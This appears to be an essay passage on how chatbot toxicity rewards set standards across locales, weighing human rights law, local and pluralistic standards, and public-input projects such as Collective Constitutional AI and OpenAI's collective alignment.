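As of early December 2026, researchers have only a few weeks left to repeat the comparison with Perspective, which closes at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and is not helping users move to another service. Researchers could measure how Perspective's scores differed between groups, but they couldn't inspect its training to find out why, and some results changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without notice.

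### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders face similar limits with chatbots. Suppose researchers ask ChatGPT for a retort 100 times from Quito and 100 times from Seville, and it uses *fregar* often in Quito but never in Seville. This would be good evidence that the system treats the two places differently. But the answers alone would not show whether the cause was a reward that varies by locale, a hidden instruction about Spain, a separate filter that blocks the word there, or a single reward that responds to some regional detail in the request.

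OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that testing can't cover all of the company's promises, because some concern the intent of training and the limits on deployment, which go beyond directly measurable behavior. For example, a user can check whether a response includes a notice about missing content but can't easily discover an omission without one.

Complaints and appeals can reveal errors that testers would not think to look for, but they depend on people knowing that something has happened. They miss people who avoid a word because moderators might remove it, and chatbot users who receive a blander answer than the model would once have given. Researchers can reach some of these people through interviews and surveys, which the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, used in its studies of moderation in languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili.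 This kind of evidence can reveal problems but can't establish how often they occur across a whole platform. Even the Oversight Board had to rely on Meta to learn how many removals *shaheed* caused.

The most important missing facts about a reward are how many annotators came from each locale, what instructions they received, and how the developer combined their answers. In the example with three locales, a small change in one locale's share of the annotators changed which retort won. OpenAI's localization policy contains no such figures, so readers can't use it to work out how much people in any country influence what ChatGPT classifies as an insult.

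## Arguments over whether one multilingual reward can be legitimate

Even if a developer published all those figures, people could still disagree about whether to accept the reward. Suppose a woman in Seville learned that Spaniards had supplied 2% of the judgments behind a chatbot's toxicity reward. She could ask why the people who supplied the other 98% should decide which insults the chatbot will help somebody write to her.

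### Reasons to accept a standard

Scholars use *legitimacy* in two senses. In the sociological sense, a standard is legitimate if the people subject to it accept it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if they have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen a different standard. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the sociological sense. The normative sense is more useful for a toxicity reward, because most users have never heard of the reward and so have neither accepted nor rejected it.

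Legitimacy is also separate from alignment, as that article emphasizes. Even if a reward predicted its annotators' choices perfectly, it would still be unclear what right a company has to apply those choices to everyone else.

The woman in Seville could have four kinds of reason to accept the reward. The standard itself may be good, for example because it protects her from sexist abuse. The procedure that produced it may have given people like her a fair say. She may be able to challenge it by reporting a mistake to someone who has to respond. Or she may be free to choose a different system.

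A standard can do well on one of these grounds and badly on another. A company could write an excellent rule without consulting anybody, and a fair vote could produce a rule that hurts a small minority. Freedom to choose is an especially weak ground when the rule is about insults. Users who dislike one chatbot's manners can switch to another, but the people who receive the messages it writes for users don't have that choice. Switching may not change much either, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 models from several companies expressed similar values in English.

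### The case for one standard

Igbo and Swahili speakers have the same claim to protection from abuse as English speakers, but companies left to deal with each country separately have not protected them equally. Douek (2018) points out in *U.N. Special Rapporteur’s Latest Report on Online Content Regulation* that social media companies respond to the governments of strong states or valuable markets and can neglect the rest. Facebook devoted few resources to moderation in Myanmar while hate speech there fueled ethnic violence. The Sri Lankan government struggled to get the company's attention until it blocked most social media.

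The best-known proposal for a shared standard comes from David Kaye, who was then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression. Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, recommended that companies base their content rules on international human rights law instead of national laws or their own interests. Under that law, a restriction on speech has to pass three tests:

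- **Legality:** the rule must be public and precise enough for people to tell what it forbids.
- **Legitimacy:** it must serve a recognized aim, such as protecting other people's rights. (This is a narrower use of the word.)
- **Necessity and proportionality:** it must actually serve that aim, and do so with the least possible burden on speech.

A restriction can also aim to protect public morals, but the UN's Human Rights Committee has cautioned that such restrictions should not derive "exclusively from a single tradition".

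A shared standard gives companies a reason to refuse government demands. Pakistan banned YouTube for three years, which led Google to create a local version that was open to government demands to remove "offensive" content. Under Kenyan election guidelines in 2017, platforms were expected to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents" within 24 hours. Kaye warns that governments often use broad laws against blasphemy or offensive speech as pretexts. A toxicity reward that follows local opinion would make such pretexts easier to use, because a government could present its demand as a request to respect local sensitivities. A company that already applies different standards in different countries would find it harder to justify refusing.

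Human rights can also protect minorities from the majority in their own country. In CREHate, raters from different cultural groups disagreed about whether a post praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality was harmful. A gay Ugandan has a claim to protection regardless of how most Ugandans would label the post.

However, human rights law settles less than this case suggests. Douek notes that it doesn't bind companies, that its sources conflict and that tribunals interpret them inconsistently. The United States has formally refused to be bound by treaty provisions that restrict speech more than its own constitution allows. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of an AI system. Rights against violence have wide support but don't answer many questions, such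 as whether a curt reply is too rude. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them, and they don't answer that question either.

Kaye was also writing about users' posts, so the comparison with chatbots is imperfect. A platform restricts a user's speech when it deletes a post, but a user can still write an insult that a chatbot declines to write. Human rights law therefore seems to leave developers more room to be strict about rude language from a chatbot than about what people post. The difference is smaller when a chatbot refuses to explain what critics of a religion believe, because freedom of expression includes the right to receive information.

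A shared standard also doesn't require the same words to get the same score everywhere. If a reward enforced a rule against demeaning women but gave the reply with *fregar* the same score in Spain and Ecuador, it would misapply the rule in one of the two countries. Kaye similarly warns that automated moderation based on the norms of a company's home country risks serious discrimination elsewhere. Equal protection depends on local knowledge, so the argument for a shared standard doesn't justify a pooled reward.

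### The case for local standards

Gabriel starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people can reason carefully and still disagree about how to live. Even someone who had found the true morality could not expect to convince everyone with evidence and argument. Building one moral doctrine into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination if the technology is powerful.

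This objection applies to a pooled reward, which is harder to defend than a moral doctrine because nobody argued for its standard. That standard depends partly on where the developer happened to recruit annotators. People have little reason to accept a result that slightly different recruitment could have reversed, as in the three-locale example.

The other argument for local standards is that communities know what harms them, while outsiders can misread a phrase such as "jump down MRT track" or miss what is wrong with the prompt about the Badjao. Kaye suggests that companies consult a wide range of Indigenous groups before judging images containing nudity, because outsiders may not understand the images' cultural or artistic context.

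These two arguments support different conclusions. If the only reason to defer to local people is that they know more, a developer with a universal standard should consult them about what words mean and whom they hurt, but could still reject a local view that abuse of a minority is acceptable. If the objection to imposing values is right, local people should also have authority over the standard itself.

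Gabriel considers a version of this stronger claim, in which an AI system follows the principles of justice that the society around it endorses. He finds the idea appealing but gives three reasons why it works only up to a point. First, some societies support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, groups with decent but different moralities can come into conflict, for example if a message acceptable in Quito insults someone in Seville. Third, Gabriel doubts that developers could easily divide a global technology into national versions. This third reason is weaker now that companies can adapt one model for many countries, but the other two still apply.

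### Who speaks for a locale?

Someone has to define a local standard, and a national government is the obvious candidate. An elected government has some authority to speak for its people, but its mandate is to make laws, which is different from deciding what counts as rude. Governments also have an interest in how chatbots discuss them, as the reported plans for a version of ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates illustrate.

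Annotators have no mandate to represent their countries. A developer may treat five people on a crowdwork site as "Singapore" because they live there and were available. A representative survey would be better, but most of the variation between raters in offensiveness ratings is within countries, so any national standard would overrule many of the people it is supposed to represent. If 53% of a country's people find an answer offensive, the other 47% could object to the national standard for the same reason that their country objects to a global one.

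Defenders of local standards reply that one person has more influence among five million people than among a billion, and may find it easier to complain in their own language to an organization in their own country. These advantages are real, but they depend on local institutions. A Thai user who wants to discuss the monarchy, for example, may be better off with a standard from abroad.

### Communities and individuals instead of countries

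Pluralists reject the assumption that standards should be set country by country. A religious group, a circle of friends or a single user could each have a different standard for the answers they read.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model could reflect diverse views. Suppose a user asks whether "Vete a fregar a otra parte" is offensive:

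- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it explains both the Ecuadorean and the Spanish reading.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of a feminist in Madrid.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If 30% of them consider the reply harmless, it says so about 30% of the time.

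All three can be useful when the user wants to know what people think. They are less suitable for deciding what abuse a model should write. The fact that 30% of a population would accept a slur is a poor reason for a model to use it in 30% of conversations. Presenting several views also doesn't settle whether the model should write an insult.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Communities with their own rewards would need such methods too, because their members disagree, as the annotators who judged reclaimed slurs did.

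Kaye offers some support for community standards. He encourages platforms to host closed groups that moderate themselves, because these groups give vulnerable people a place to talk and let members test unpopular ideas. Their rules would still have to meet basic human rights standards.

That condition matters because a community's members can consent to crude language among themselves but not on behalf of the people they insult. A group of gay friends may welcome a joke with a reclaimed slur, but a group that harasses gay people may be just as united in wanting the slur, and a reward fitted to its preferences would make the chatbot more useful for harassment. The principle Gabriel takes from John Stuart Mill, that people may do as they wish unless they harm others, separates these cases in theory. In practice, a chatbot often can't tell who will read its answer. Some members, such as teenagers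 in a strict religious household, may also be unable to leave their community easily, so they may not have accepted the standard its leaders chose.

### A shared floor and the margin of appreciation

Many proposals combine these positions by setting a minimum standard for everyone and leaving the rest to countries, communities or users. OpenAI's localization policy, for example, forbids persecution everywhere but allows changes of tone. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues, who later built PRISM, proposed letting users adapt a model to themselves within limits set by organizations and by national or international authorities. Letting national authorities help set these limits brings back the problem of censorship unless something also limits those authorities.

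European human rights law has decades of experience with this problem. The European Court of Human Rights applies one treaty to 46 countries but allows each some discretion, called the *margin of appreciation*, in how it restricts certain rights. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), an English court had convicted a publisher over a schoolbook that included frank advice about sex. The European Court accepted the conviction, reasoning that European countries had no uniform idea of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge local needs. But it held that freedom of expression covers ideas that offend or shock, and that it would supervise how countries used their discretion.

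The margin is narrower when the restriction affects an especially intimate part of someone's life, and when European countries largely agree. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Court ruled against Northern Ireland's laws criminalizing sex between men, despite strong local support for them.

In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), by contrast, the Court found no violation when Austrian authorities seized a satirical film about Christianity before a cinema in Innsbruck could show it, partly because most people in the surrounding region of Tyrol were Catholic. The audience would have been adults and older teenagers who chose to attend, so the decision let a local majority's feelings restrict what willing viewers could see.

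For a toxicity reward, the doctrine suggests wide local discretion over swearing and formality and much less over abuse of minorities. The Innsbruck cinema case also shows the risk of deferring to a local majority. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that international courts should not defer to national majorities in conflicts with minorities, who can't rely on national politics to protect them. The UN's Human Rights Committee states in General Comment 34 (2011), which Kaye's report repeatedly cites, that the scope of freedom of expression doesn't depend on a margin of appreciation. A developer who promises to follow "human rights law" would therefore still have to choose between the Committee's approach to local discretion and that of the European Court of Human Rights.

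A shared floor also has to hold during training, even when an answer that breaks it scores well locally. A developer might subtract a penalty from the local reward whenever an answer breaks a shared rule. In locale 2 of the earlier example, the retort with *fregar* scored 2.20 points above the polite answer, so with a penalty of 1 it would still score 1.20 points higher. To prevent this, the developer would have to rule out every answer that breaks the shared rule before comparing local scores. Even then, the floor would depend on the classifier that detects violations, which may miss an insult in a language it handles poorly.

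### What happened when developers asked the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to give the public a say in a model's rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company couldn't track race. They also screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot tests had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

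Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. An algorithm sorted them into two opinion groups by how they voted. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

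Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose group A contains 90% of participants and 95% of them agree with a statement, but only 30% of group B do. Pooling all the votes would give 88.5% support, while GAC would be 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The effective threshold was 0.723, so the statement would fail. GAC protects a minority much more than pooling does, but only if its members vote differently enough to form a group. With only two groups, a small community targeted by a particular slur would probably be absorbed into one of them.

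The formula would also be hard to apply to many countries. If two groups support a statement equally, it passes when about 85% of each group supports it. With ten groups, it would need about 97% support in each. Unless the team lowered the threshold, a global version might keep only rules so general that almost nobody disputes them.

The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's employees had written, but it emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The team trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with an especially large difference for disability, and the two models were equally good at language and mathematics. The paper reports a barely significant difference in harmlessness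 in favor of Anthropic's constitution. The gap was 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53% of direct comparisons.

Huang and colleagues left the hardest questions out of the constitution because the groups disagreed on them. They excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. They acknowledge that they also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

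One of the principles is that the model should choose the answer that is least racist or sexist. Most people in Quito and Madrid might accept that principle and still disagree about how to judge the reply with *fregar*. The American participants had a say in the principle, but not in how the model would apply it to Spanish.

Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, is unusually open about the organizers' influence. The organizers chose which public to consult, wrote 21 example statements, removed unsuitable proposals, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions. The project's two models were for research, but the work had some effect on Anthropic's products. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), Anthropic added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights.

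OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a more international group of roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by how well they followed OpenAI's Model Spec, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

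The 80% figure doesn't measure how many people approve of the Model Spec, because OpenAI didn't ask participants to read and comment on the whole document. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. GPT-5's judgments might have matched the participants' fairly often even if the rules had been different.

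Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience on any political topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass manipulation. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults. The company may have been right about manipulation, since participants judged single answers and didn't have to consider the effect of giving them to millions of people. But because the company could refuse any proposal, the process was closer to consultation than to shared control.

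OpenAI was also less likely to adopt proposals that affected rules with more authority. The public would therefore probably have the least influence over the root-level ban on hateful content, which is the rule that matters most for slurs. OpenAI did not ask participants to approve the final wording of the proposals, and it concedes that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

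*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows what can happen to minority views when someone summarizes them. The full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria, written in advance or by participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for Islamic context, another asked the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and a third asked for a discussion of patriarchal power.

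The team also produced a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For the Senegal prompt, these were a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, and the request for Islamic context was dropped. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. Yet it predicted people's rankings of new answers about as well as the full version, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to keep the minority's criteria.

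*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that neither company has fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations into its models. These projects are evidence that developers can collect public input and turn it into rules, but they are weaker evidence that the public has much control over the rules developers use.

### Who draws the line?

Someone has to decide where a shared minimum standard ends and local discretion begins. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that moral alignment requires a procedure for telling legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. Agreement on general principles isn't enough. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm, but differed substantially over what those principles meant and how to apply them. People in many countries may likewise agree to ban hate speech but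 disagree about whether a particular joke qualifies as hate speech.

In Europe, national authorities make the initial decision and a separate court can overrule them. With a chatbot, the same company usually writes the rule, interprets it, trains the reward and decides whether the result is acceptable. OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a public document that people can criticize and help to improve, but publishing it doesn't give critics a right to an answer.

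Kaye proposed an independent "social media council", modeled on the councils that hear complaints about newspapers. It would handle user complaints from across the industry and help build a kind of case law, so that people could see how companies apply their rules. The Oversight Board has filled part of this role for Meta, for example in its opinion on *shaheed*. OpenAI's localization policy doesn't mention a comparable body.

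A similar council for chatbots would need the unpublished details about annotators as well as the model's answers, because a reward produces a number without a reason. It would also have to accept complaints from people who have never used the chatbot. The woman in Seville may not know she has grounds to complain, because the insult comes from a man's account with no sign that a chatbot wrote it.
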